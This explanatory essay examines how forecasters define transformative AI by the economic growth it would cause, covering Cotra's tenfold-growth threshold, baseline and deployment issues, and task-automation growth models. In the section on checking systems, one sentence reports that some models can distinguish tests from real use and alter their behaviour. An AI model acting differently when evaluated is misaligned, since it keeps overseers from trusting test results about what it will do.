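# Defining a transformative AI task by the economic growth it would cause

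## Economic growth, automated work and trained models: the background

Some forecasters of artificial intelligence define the technology they are predicting by its effect on the economy. They call a task transformative if a computer program that solved it, and that people used wherever it was profitable, would make the world economy grow several times faster than in some reference year. Most of the problems with this definition come from combining the measurement of economic growth with the training of machine learning models, two subjects that usually have little to do with each other.

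The tasks that might transform the economy tend to be ones that nobody can state exactly. Chess is easy to state and score. The rules determine who has won, and ratings put players on a common scale, so it is clear whether a program plays at grandmaster level. A program can also play itself millions of times. But chess is a tiny part of what people pay for, and programs have outplayed the best humans for decades with no visible effect on growth. A program that did scientific research as well as good scientists do, cheaply and in many copies, might change the economy a great deal. Yet there is no agreed score for research, because citations arrive years late, referees disagree, and some valuable results looked minor when they appeared.

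### World output and its growth rate

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. One country's exports are another's imports, so trade cancels out and GWP is the sum of all countries' gross domestic products (GDP). The World Bank puts GWP at about 180 trillion dollars for 2025, in 2021 prices and adjusted for differences in price levels between countries. It was 133 trillion in 2015, so it grew by an average of about 3% a year. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

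A quantity that grows at a constant rate g doubles after T years, where (1 + g)^T = 2. Taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 3% a year, g is 0.03 and T is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. Faster rates shorten this quickly.

| Growth per year | Multiple of 3% | Doubling time | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 23.4 years | 1.3 |
| 6% | 2 | 11.9 years | 1.8 |
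| 15% | 5 | 5.0 years | 4.0 |
| 30% | 10 | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

Tenfold faster growth, the multiple in the best-known definition, thus means a world economy that doubles in under three years.

A growth threshold stated as a multiple of a baseline year's rate needs a baseline year that was reasonably ordinary. World output fell by 2.8% in 2020 and rose by 6.5% in 2021, so a threshold of ten times the baseline rate would be 65% growth if the baseline were 2021, but a 28% fall if it were 2020.

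### A higher level or faster growth

A new technology can speed up growth temporarily. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the light bulb as an example in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. Workplaces that installed electric light got more done per hour, so productivity grew faster while the bulbs were spreading. Once every workplace had them, productivity growth returned to its old rate, but output per hour remained higher than it would have been without them.

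*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of published estimates, includes a calculation in which AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and cognitive work accounts for 60% of the value the economy produces. The result is a one-time gain of 18% of output (0.3 × 0.6). If a world economy growing at 3% a year takes ten years to absorb that gain, growth rises to about 4.7% for those ten years and then falls back to 3%. The same collection has a projection in which AI also keeps the annual growth rate one percentage point higher. Because that increase compounds, after about 17 years it has added more to output than the one-time gain.

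Growth also depends on the speed of adoption. If firms absorbed the whole 18% within one year, growth that year would be above 21%, seven times the baseline, and would return to 3% the next year. This one-year jump would qualify as a transformation under a threshold that specifies a multiple but no duration, though probably nobody uses the word that way.

Baily and colleagues contrast the light bulb with two inventions whose effects on growth lasted longer. Factories that replaced belts with electric dynamos, wires and motors could then rearrange the whole floor, and further innovations followed, each with its own temporary boost to growth. The compound microscope made research more efficient, so its benefits extended to whatever researchers went on to discover. They judge that generative AI (programs that produce text, code, images and the like) resembles both. They add that its contribution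 to growth depends on how fast the economy adopts it, and that economies have historically been slow to adopt revolutionary technologies. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek survey models in which AI could permanently raise the growth rate, and others in which it could lower it, even below zero.

### Productivity and automated work

Over the long run, income per person can keep rising only if productivity does. Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, calls productivity growth the speed limit on material living standards. A broad measure of it is total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a handbook chapter on methods, starts from the equation

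Q = A × f(K, L)

where Q is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour and A is the state of technology. Nobody observes A directly. Statisticians infer its growth by subtracting from the growth of output whatever the growth of the inputs explains:

growth of A = growth of Q − (w_K × growth of K) − (w_L × growth of L)

The weights w_K and w_L are the shares of income that go to capital and labour, and they sum to 1. If w_K is 0.3 and w_L is 0.7, and output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, then TFP growth is 3 − 1.2 − 0.7, or 1.1%. This remainder includes the effects of better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms as well as new technology, so a rise in TFP does not by itself show that AI caused it.

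Ordinary changes in productivity growth are far smaller than a several-fold acceleration of the whole economy. Syverson (2026) calculates that an increase from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, if it lasted, would leave GDP per person 7% higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been. Syverson calls that substantial but hardly unprecedented, because the rate was nearly 3% in the boom of 1995 to 2004.

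Some economists take such an acceleration seriously because AI could loosen the limit that labour places on growth. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes labour as the bottleneck of the industrial economy. Firms can build more machines and factories but not more workers, and an extra machine adds little when there is nobody to run it. If software and robots could do the work, output could grow roughly as fast as the economy could add computers and robots. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, adds an argument about ideas in its essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. Doubling the number of workers and all their tools would more than double output, because the larger workforce would also come up with more ideas, and one person can use an idea without taking it away from anyone else.

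This process has limits. Korinek names land, raw materials and perhaps energy as things that could stay scarce. A program that automates only part of the work also leaves people as the bottleneck for the rest, so the effect on growth depends heavily on which task the program solves. TFP is an awkward measure of the process because the Bureau's equation treats technical progress as neutral between capital and labour. A program that replaces workers substitutes capital for labour, so much of the extra output could appear in the statistics as growth of capital.

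### Training a model

Developers create a trained model by adjusting it on examples, rather than by writing out the steps as they would for an ordinary program. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of sorting photographs into dogs and cats. A programmer would struggle to put the difference into instructions, so developers start with a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, or parameters, begin at random. They feed it a million correctly labeled photographs. For each one, the network produces a guess, a score measures how bad the guess was, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the score. After enough rounds, the guesses are good even for photographs that were not in the training set.

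Where the right answers are known, the score is a loss, a number that training pushes down. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the photograph shows a dog and the model put 90% on "dog", the loss is 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30. Language models learn in the same way, with the next word (or piece of a word) in a text as the right answer. Where there are no answers to copy, developers use an environment, such as a chessboard with its rules, and a reward, a number that training pushes up. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a defeat, but the reward doesn't show which of its forty moves led to that result. A machine learning (ML) problem is a task that comes with a score and either data or an environment.

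Researchers measure the computation used to train a model in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. The total is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, so doubling both requires about four times the FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of that expert review. A machine performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that many.

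Developers now usually train a model in stages, first on a large and varied body of data and then refining it for narrower tasks. The *AI Safety Report 2026* from heise online, another account of the same review, reports that improvements in capability come increasingly from the later refinement. A model may learn much of what it needs for a task like research from predicting text, before anyone has found a way to score research, but refinement still requires some way of telling good work from bad.

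Karnofsky thinks the plan might fail because the model needs a huge number of tries at the task, and arranging them may be prohibitively difficult for research, even with enough money for computing power. Some long tasks can be broken into short ones. For example, a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay one sentence at a time. It is much less clear whether a research project can be broken up this way. The cost of training depends heavily on what forecasters call the effective horizon length, which is how much experience a model needs before one training example shows whether it did better or worse.

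### Checking a finished system

Training a system to do a task and verifying that the finished system can do it require different kinds of score. A training score has to be cheap and automatic, since training uses it millions of times, and it has to register small improvements, since these guide the adjustments to the system. A verification test can be slow and expensive. For example, a panel of scientists could spend a year with a system and judge its work. A clinical trial can establish whether a drug that an AI system designed cures anyone, but nobody could run a million clinical trials to produce a training score.

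A score that works well for training is not necessarily a good test of what a model can do. Next-word loss is a very exact score, but a low value does not show whether the model could run a laboratory. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, are better tests, but Baily and colleagues note a dispute over how much benchmark results reveal about the practical tasks they resemble. The results are even weaker evidence if developers train against the benchmark, because the model may have learned the quirks of the test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, which makes even a well-designed test harder to trust.

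In chess, wins can be used both to train a system and to verify its ability. Research would probably need one score for training and another for verification, plus an argument that progress on the first leads to success on the second. Growth in gross world product (GWP), which is what forecasters care about, is useless for training because the economy produces only one figure a year, and that figure also reflects every other influence on growth. It works as a test only after firms have put the system to use on a large scale, which is late for a warning.

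### Fixing what a forecast is about

Forecasters have to settle these details before they can give a date. FutureSearch's guide to writing forecasting questions, *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, gives a simple example. The question "Will Waymo expand to London?", about the driverless-taxi company, has no answer until someone defines "expand", which could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger. Those events may be months apart. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that longer periods make the problem worse, because the world has more time to change in ways that leave the question without a clear answer.

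*'Operationalizable' questions*, a set of guidelines for question writers, recommends a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could answer it definitively. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails, because someone who could see the whole future would still have to ask what counts as decline.

The question "When will AI be transformative?" fails in the same way. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* finds the word applied to anything from modest reorganisation within industries to a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. One forecaster could say 2030 and another 2060 and disagree only about what the word means. "Artificial general intelligence", which people often define as software that can do everything a human can, is not much better. Epoch AI asks whether such a system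 has to surpass all humans, the top tenth or the median person. It also asks why the milestone should be a single all-round system, when a collection of narrower programs might change the world first. Its essay concludes that effects on the world make a more useful target. Economic growth is one such effect, and statistical agencies already publish figures for it.

An outcome such as GWP growing by 30% in a year is enough to define what a date forecast predicts, but estimating training compute requires knowing roughly how large the model is and what it trains on, which a definition by impact doesn't specify. The point comes up in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview with Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 "biological anchors" forecast. The interviewer worried that a definition by impact leaves open what the program looks like and what it does. Cotra thought this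 was useful for communicating what matters, but said that when thinking about strategy, she and her colleagues more specifically have in mind one deep learning model, or a cluster of models with roughly similar designs, that together automate enough tasks to accelerate growth to that degree.

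## The 2020 definition: software that would speed up world growth tenfold

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, wanted a term for the kind of AI that would justify making AI one of its main priorities. It compared causes partly by their most extreme plausible outcomes, and Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, could think of no larger changes in history than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) therefore defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to one of those revolutions.

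Karnofsky acknowledged that this leaves a great deal to judgment and added a longer definition. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits any of these descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing some other technology that people come to credit as the main cause of such a transition.
- AI systems that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages.
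- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI that is itself the main cause of such a transition.

Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought anything meeting the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter. The description based on jobs is the only one a reader could apply without first deciding what is comparable to an industrial revolution. It specifies a share of wages, a year and a price, but no growth rate. Karnofsky expected such AI to be enough for a major economic transformation. He also expected a system with such broad abilities to far surpass people in some fields, and so probably to fit one of the other descriptions too.

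In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood it, often picturing something much smaller, perhaps because the popular phrase "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a far more modest change. To show the intended size, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. In the charts, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution is much larger than any associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

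*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) defines transformative AI (TAI) as software with at least "as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution", and measures that impact by economic growth. Gross world product grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, software is transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times faster, assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so transformative AI would have to raise growth to 20–30%. The economy would double every 3.8 years at 20% growth and every 2.6 years at 30%.

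### Why ten times?

The tenfold figure depends on which years are compared. World growth kept rising after 1850, from about 1% to about 3% a year, so comparing 1700 with the present gives a thirtyfold acceleration, and thirty times today's rate would be 90% a year.

It also depends on comparing ratios. In percentage points, the Industrial Revolution added only 0.9 to annual growth by 1850. Adding 0.9 points today would raise growth from 3% to 3.9%, which would be strong growth for a decade but nothing like a revolution. The ratio seems the better choice because it tracks how quickly the world changes for the people living in it. During the Industrial Revolution, the economy's doubling time fell from about 700 years to about 70. In an AXRP interview with Filan, Cotra explains the threshold by describing a similar fall, from 25 years to two and a half.

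A forecaster who finds tenfold too demanding could pick a lower multiple. The required growth rate also depends on whether the ordinary rate is 2% or 3%.

| Multiple | Growth if the baseline is 2% | Doubling time | Growth if the baseline is 3% | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 35.0 years | 3% | 23.4 years |
| 3 | 6% | 11.9 years | 9% | 8.0 years |
| 5 | 10% | 7.3 years | 15% | 5.0 years |
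| 10 | 20% | 3.8 years | 30% | 2.6 years |

If world growth tripled from 3% to 9% a year, the whole world would grow about as fast as China did in the three decades after 1980. That would be extraordinary, because China could adopt machines and methods that richer countries already had, and the world as a whole has no richer economy to copy. But at least one large economy has sustained growth of about 9%, while none has sustained the 30% that a tenfold rise would mean.

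The choice of growth rate probably affects what kind of AI qualifies, as well as when it arrives. A program that did much of the world's work and left the rest to people might be enough for 9% growth. Growth of 30% leaves much less room for people to be a bottleneck, because everything the program can't do would have to keep pace with an economy that doubles every 32 months.

Cotra's definition specifies a tenfold increase in growth but not how long the faster growth must last. The Industrial Revolution is little help, because its tenfold acceleration took about 150 years. In the interview with Filan, Cotra said that if someone dropped a transformative model into the world today, the economy would double within a couple of years and keep accelerating. This rules out a one-year jump in output, but it is a further condition that a forecaster using only the tenfold figure would miss.

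### If AI has already raised growth

The definition also depends on a baseline growth rate. Cotra writes of accelerating "the prevailing rate of growth", and gives the example of a model trained in 2020, which would have to double the world economy by about 2024. World output shrank in 2020, so the prevailing rate has to mean the usual 2–3% of recent decades.

The harder problem is that AI may raise the prevailing rate. Suppose that three generations of software arrive over fifteen years. The first raises world growth from 3% to 6%, the second raises it to 15%, and the third raises it to 30%. Each generation multiplies the rate that prevailed just before it by only 2 or 2.5, so none of them is transformative, although together they produce the tenfold acceleration that the definition describes. The threshold also rises with growth. Once growth is 6%, ten times the prevailing rate is 60%,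 which would require the economy to double every 18 months.

This matters because Cotra expects growth to rise in stages. One of her estimates of training cost implied a substantial chance that a company could have trained a transformative model in 2020 or very soon afterwards. She doubted it, partly because the value that machine learning adds each year would have had to jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, and growth from about 3% to about 30%, with no intermediate stage. If growth normally rises in stages and the baseline rises with it, there could be no AI that counts as transformative even while world output doubles every three years.

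Fixing the baseline at 3% removes that problem, because the threshold is then always 30% growth. But it makes it less clear which software to credit. In the example, the last generation brought growth to the threshold, but growth had already reached 15% before it arrived.

Cotra's phrase about dropping a model into the world today suggests another way to handle this, which is to ask what the model would have done to the economy of 2020 with none of its predecessors around. The last generation of models might well pass that test by itself, and perhaps the one before it would too. But nobody can observe the result. A judge in 2040 would have to imagine the economy of 2020, which had fewer computers and robots, receiving a program from twenty years later. A program could fail the test merely because 2020 had too few chips to run enough copies of it. It could also pass while adding little to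 the economy of its own time, because other programs already did the same work.

Karnofsky's description based on jobs needs a fixed year for a similar reason. Cotra points out that technology has already automated most of the work that people did in 1500, which was mainly farming, and that past waves of automation have had little or no long-run effect on the share of people who can find jobs. People moved to other work, so a threshold of "most of the jobs that people do now", with no date attached, would change every time they moved. Specifying 2016 keeps the threshold fixed. The example of 1500 also shows how much speed matters, since if machines take five centuries to take over most of a given year's work, the world economy can still be growing at 3% a year.

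For now, the choice of baseline makes hardly any difference. World growth is still close to 3%, so the latest growth rate and the average of recent decades give nearly the same threshold. The two thresholds will diverge once AI noticeably changes world growth, which is also when people will most want to know whether growth has reached the threshold.

### Software, and how much of it

The word "software" excludes other inventions that could speed up growth enough, such as a very cheap source of energy. Software can do physical work, such as construction or nursing, only by controlling robots, so that work counts only if the robots already exist or firms could build them quickly. Cotra told Filan that she pictures a virtual human who does what a person could do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly.

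Software can also cause growth indirectly. If a program designed the cheap energy source, the power stations would raise output directly, but the program would have caused the acceleration. Karnofsky explicitly included this case in his description of AI that does the work of scientists, and Cotra's definition also permits it.

The definition covers "a computer program or collection of computer programs", and "collection" is broad enough to include all the software in the world. If gradual improvements to thousands of separate products raised growth to 30% in 2060, the collection would qualify, but there would be no single program whose arrival anyone could have forecast.

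Cotra avoids this difficulty by estimating something narrower, the computation needed to train a single transformative model. In a guide to the forecast, Epoch AI describes this as a model that would have an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution once many copies of it were running. Epoch AI adds that the effects need not come from a single model, but that assuming so is arguably still a good proxy for when several models together might have them. The assumption is useful because a single model has a definite size and training run, so the computation can be estimated without first specifying a collection of models.

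The date for the narrower target, a single model that could transform the economy alone, can differ from the date for transformative software in general. Cotra told Filan that several specialised models, together with some conventional programming, might transform the economy before anyone could train such a model. Rohin Shah, a researcher who summarised the forecast in the comments on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), lists two such shortcuts. Developers might combine many separate AI services, or they might build an "unbalanced" model, far better than people at some things and worse at others, which would be cheaper than a model with a human-like spread of abilities. Transformative software could also be delayed, because a developer who could afford the computation might still lack suitable data or training environments.

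Requiring a single model also affects how efficiently the model must learn. A collection can include one program that answers customer calls and another that checks computer code, each trained on its own examples. A single model that had to transform the economy by itself would face work that its training hadn't covered. Cotra concludes that it would probably need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. A collection could do without this ability, at least as long as people were available to train a new program for each new kind of work.

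### "Everywhere that it would be economically profitable"

The most unusual part of Cotra's definition is its assumption that people would use the software everywhere it would be profitable. The threshold applies to the growth the software would cause under that assumption, whether or not people actually use it that widely.

Suppose a program could raise growth to 30%, but laws and professional rules keep it out of industries that produce four-fifths of world output. If the remaining fifth grows by 30% in the first year and everything else by the usual 3%, the world economy grows by 8.4%, well short of 30%. The program counts as transformative only because of the clause. Without the clause, it would not qualify until the rules changed, even if the software itself stayed the same.

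The clause separates a forecast about technology from one about politics and habit. In comments on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Shah lists obstacles that the forecast may have underrated, including a public backlash that delays the use of transformative systems and the work of making systems reliable enough to use. Allowing for such obstacles, Shah would move the median date from Cotra's 2050 to 2055 or 2060. These two obstacles should count differently, because a backlash delays the growth but not the date of transformative AI, since the program already exists and would be profitable. Unreliability does delay transformative AI, because a program that makes expensive mistakes isn't profitable.

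Whether a program is "profitable" depends on prices, which change. A program that does a clerk's job using 200,000 dollars' worth of computing a year is profitable almost nowhere. If the price of computing falls until the same program costs 2,000 dollars a year, it is profitable in most countries and may have become transformative without anybody changing it. Prices would also shift as the program spread. The first million copies might replace expensive workers and earn a great deal, while the next billion would compete with one another, with people who now accept lower wages, and for a limited supply of chips. A forecaster has to choose between measuring profitability at today's prices and at the prices that would hold once the program was everywhere. Only the second makes sense for a claim about the whole economy, and estimating those prices requires a model of the economy.

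Laws raise a similar question. If a hospital would be fined for letting a program diagnose patients, using it there isn't profitable, so on a literal reading the hospital doesn't count. The definition would then depend on politics again. It is more useful to count the hospital if the program would be profitable there were it legal, but the wording doesn't settle this.

Karnofsky's job-based description sets a simpler condition, that the AI cost about as much as employing people. An accountant could check that against wages without modelling the economy. One weakness is that an employer saves nothing by replacing a worker with a program that costs the same, so any gain would have to come from running far more copies than there are people to hire.

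The clause also makes forecasts hard to check. If world growth reached 30% and economists could trace it to AI, transformative AI would exist, but it might also exist unused while growth stayed at 3%. A forecaster who had predicted it for 2035 could therefore say in 2036 that the software was ready and people were slow to adopt it. Dropping the clause would make forecasts easier to check, since statistical agencies publish growth figures, but whether a forecast came true would then depend on legislatures, unions and the speed of construction as much as on AI.

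### From software to tasks

The same threshold and deployment clause determine whether a task is transformative. There may be several such tasks, and a program needs to solve only one of them to count as transformative AI. A forecaster who estimates the difficulty of a particular task, such as doing all remote work, is therefore estimating an upper limit on the difficulty of transformative AI, since another task could be easier.

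Cotra connects tasks to dates through what she calls technical difficulty. This is roughly the computation researchers would need to train a transformative model with a given year's methods, if they had about two to five years to try. For 2020, the definition allows those few years because nobody had yet tried to train such a model, and any serious attempt would have involved a good deal of engineering. If researchers had twenty years, they could invent entirely new methods, and the result would no longer measure what was possible in 2020.

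Defining the task by a tenfold increase in growth makes the estimate more precise but doesn't specify the task. A transformative task would cause that growth by definition, but nobody can train a model on "whatever would make the world economy grow by 30%", because the phrase provides neither examples nor a score. Karnofsky's description based on jobs is somewhat easier to test, since one could list the occupations of 2016 and their wages and start testing programs on them. Passing would show only that a program could do those jobs, however, and its effect on growth would still be debatable.

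### The case for defining AI by its effect

As Cotra explained to Filan, the definition doesn't describe the program itself, so forecasters who use it don't have to settle several disputed questions. People who hear that AI might change the world tend to ask whether it would have feelings or could love. Others ask whether it would be one unified program or something spread across the economy, as the machines of the Industrial Revolution were.

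The definition also doesn't require generality. Karnofsky compares transformative AI with artificial general intelligence and two other older terms, "superintelligence", an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every field of interest, and "high-level machine intelligence", which could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Any of these would probably be transformative. But an AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments to test them might bring about another industrial revolution and still be unable to do most jobs. A forecaster looking only for AI that met one of the older definitions would miss it.

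According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), some scholars adopted the term "transformative AI" because certain kinds of AI could transform society without human-level abilities. The paper cites Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, as an early precedent. In 1965 he expected machines to be able to take over any human function in an organisation, and he discussed the consequences in purely economic terms.

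A definition based on growth also makes it possible to estimate a model's economic value, which a definition based on consciousness or general intelligence does not. Replying to comments on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra suggested working out how much a rational company would spend on training a transformative model, starting from the surplus the model would create worldwide, which she thought was easy to calculate from the definition. As a rough example, if GWP is 180 trillion dollars, a year of 30% growth instead of 3% adds about 49 trillion. A company that captured 1% of that would receive about 490 billion dollars in the first year, far more than any training run has cost.

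The tenfold figure probably matters less to Cotra's forecast than it seems to. According to Epoch AI's guide, the forecast depends mostly on its biological comparisons, and she would probably have used the same ones with a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. A later Open Philanthropy report supports this by extending her framework to forecast AI that could readily do about 100% of cognitive tasks, a definition based on ability that includes no growth rate.

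The growth rate does not enter the calculation of the computation needed for training. Cotra told Filan that a virtual human would be enough to be transformative, "if not quite necessary", and that something far less capable probably would not be. The estimate then starts from the human brain. Lowering the growth multiple from ten to five would change the estimate only if someone also argued that a noticeably weaker model was enough. Defining the software by its effect therefore leaves open which abilities it needs, and the forecast depends on a judgment that a virtual human would speed up growth tenfold.

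### Transformations without growth

One objection is that AI could change the course of history without making anyone much richer. A government might use it to stay in power indefinitely by watching every citizen and putting down every protest. A small group might use it to seize control of a country. Neither would necessarily raise world output, and war or repression could well reduce it.

Karnofsky's longer definition allowed for this, since its description mentioning surveillance and autonomous weapons contains no economic test, although he added that whether a leap in surveillance would count as transformative depended on how it played out. *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum by plex, Yaakov T and Worley, also includes effects on state power and international security. Muehlhauser charted empowerment and well-being more broadly. Cotra made "as profound as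 the Industrial Revolution" measurable by translating it into growth, but this left out some of what the idea had covered.

The deployment clause is a partial reply. Under it, a system is judged by the growth it could produce in profitable use, even if its owners use it for something else. An AI that can plan a coup, talk officials into supporting it, break into computer networks and manage the country afterwards has abilities that would also be worth a great deal to ordinary businesses. It might well pass the tenfold test if used only to make money. If so, it would be transformative as soon as its developers finished training it, whatever its owners then did and whatever happened to GWP.

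The reply works much less well for narrow systems. Software that recognises faces in footage from every street camera, or steers a swarm of armed drones, has few profitable uses that are large relative to the world economy. It could be used everywhere it is profitable and still leave world growth at 3%. If such software changed who governs a large part of the world, Karnofsky's longer definition would include it and Cotra's would not. A forecaster who cares about those outcomes needs a separate definition for them, because lowering the growth multiple from ten to three would not include them.

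A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* would use Cotra's framework to forecast "AI-PONR" instead of transformative AI. This is the point of no return, after which people can do little to change how things turn out. It could come before growth speeds up tenfold, for instance if someone could take power with a system capable of only a threefold acceleration. Similarly, Open Philanthropy forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, but Muehlhauser explains that it didn't necessarily expect an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution to have happened by then, only that it might be more or less "locked in".

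## Would an automated worker or an automated researcher reach the threshold?

To estimate how hard transformative AI would be to build, a forecaster needs to identify a task that would bring it about if AI could do it. Cotra describes two capabilities that might be enough. A model might replace workers across so many jobs that large parts of the economy could grow at a pace set by how fast AI workers think. Or it might speed up research on another technology that would then raise growth tenfold. Her examples include manufacturing with atomic precision, copies of human brains running on computers, and still more powerful AI.

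An automated worker could start producing goods and services immediately, but an automated researcher would first have to invent something, which firms would then have to build and put to use. Cotra's example of a model trained in 2020 that doubles the world economy by about 2024 leaves only a couple of years for all of this. She therefore thinks the model would have to speed up research by "much more than ten-fold", although it only has to speed up economic growth tenfold. For example, if people would need sixty years to develop the technology without the model, the model would have to develop it in about two, or thirty times as fast.

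Karnofsky calls the automated researcher PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", and describes it as AI that can do essentially everything people do to advance science and technology. Cotra describes something narrower, an automated scientist or engineer that can do the hardest parts of the work. Karnofsky's broader description is safer for a growth forecast, because the hardest parts of a project aren't necessarily the slowest. An AI that still has to wait for people to prepare samples and repair the microscope might speed up research very little.

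### When part of the work becomes free

If a program did only some of the work, the rise in output would depend on how easily the economy can use more of one kind of work in place of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 1% cheaper compared with another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements. For example, a house needs both drawings and bricklaying, so extra drawings can't make up for having no bricklayer, even if they are free.

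Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, analyse a model in which output requires many equally important tasks that are complements. For example, when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, output behaves like average speed on a journey with many stretches of equal length. If a program makes half the tasks free, half the stretches take no time, so the average speed doubles. The people who used to do those tasks can help with the others, which doubles the speed on the remaining stretches, so output rises fourfold in total. If 90% of the tasks become free, the journey takes a tenth of the time and each remaining task gets ten times as many workers, so output rises a hundredfold.

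For other values of σ, let x be the amount of labour and machinery that goes into a task, with x = 1 for every task at the start. Output is

Y = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. If a share s of the tasks becomes free, x is infinite for those tasks, so x^ρ is zero and they add nothing to the average. The inputs they used to take spread over the other tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1 − s). Output started at 1, so the multiple by which it rises is

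Y = [(1 − s) × (1/(1 − s))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ))

This illustrates how bottlenecks work. It isn't a forecast, because no program makes work free and nobody knows what share of all tasks a given program would take over.

Automating a small share of tasks has a small effect on output. In 2020, Cotra thought that models trained in much the same way as those of the time could automate more than 5% of paid work or make it far more efficient. She had in mind work that comes in short, repetitive pieces, such as customer service calls. With σ at 0.5, making 5% of tasks free produces a one-time 11% increase in output.

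Even a large rise in output meets a growth threshold only if it happens quickly. A fourfold rise over ten years adds about 15% a year to growth, and over twenty years about 7%. With the usual 3%, total growth would be roughly 18% or 10%, both below the 20–30% that Cotra's definition requires. Growth would reach 30% only if the fourfold rise took about six years. The deployment clause removes delays caused by law or habit, but firms would still need time to build chips, power stations and robots, and the definition doesn't specify how much time to allow.

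### Why economists get such different numbers from one model

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, get much smaller gains from nearly the same model. They consider a case where some tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, so nobody moves to the remaining tasks. Output then rises by a factor of only 1/(1 − s)^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is the infinitely productive tasks' share of total costs. With σ at 0.5, output doubles if those tasks account for half of costs and rises tenfold if they account for 90%.

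| Tasks that become free (σ = 0.5) | Do workers move to the other tasks? | Rise in output | Added growth per year over 10 years | Added growth per year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | No | 2-fold | 7% | 4% |
| Half | Yes | 4-fold | 15% | 7% |
| 90% | No | 10-fold | 26% | 12% |
| 90% | Yes | 100-fold | 58% | 26% |

The better assumption depends on the time period. An accountant can't become a nurse or an electrician within a year, so the smaller figures are more realistic in the short run. Over a few decades, people do change occupations, as they did when they moved out of farming. This is a problem for a growth threshold because the quick transitions that would produce the fastest growth also give people the least time to change jobs.

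The choice of σ matters about as much. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, accounts for about a third of US output. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, output would rise by 18% with σ at 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5, and would more than triple at 0.75. Doing the same for software alone, which is about 2% of the economy, would raise output by only about 2% with σ at 0.5.

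Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of between 0.45 and 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. They think the gains would be massive unless σ were below about a third, which is perhaps lower than the evidence supports. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They point out that the elasticity between capital and labour differs from the elasticity between tasks, because when wages rise, firms also hand over whole tasks from people to machines. Estimates for capital and labour may therefore be too high for tasks. But a low σ doesn't by itself rule out explosive growth. Even at 0.3, the formula gives a 27-fold rise in output if 90% of tasks become free and the workers move, compared with a rise of less than threefold if they stay.

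Treating the automated work as free also inflates the results. Erdil and Besiroglu note that even an AI that could do every task could raise output at most tenfold if it supplied only nine times the input each task already has.

### When machines can do everything

If AI can do every task, people are no longer a bottleneck, and growth depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. Trammell and Korinek begin with the simplest case:

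Y = A × K + B × L

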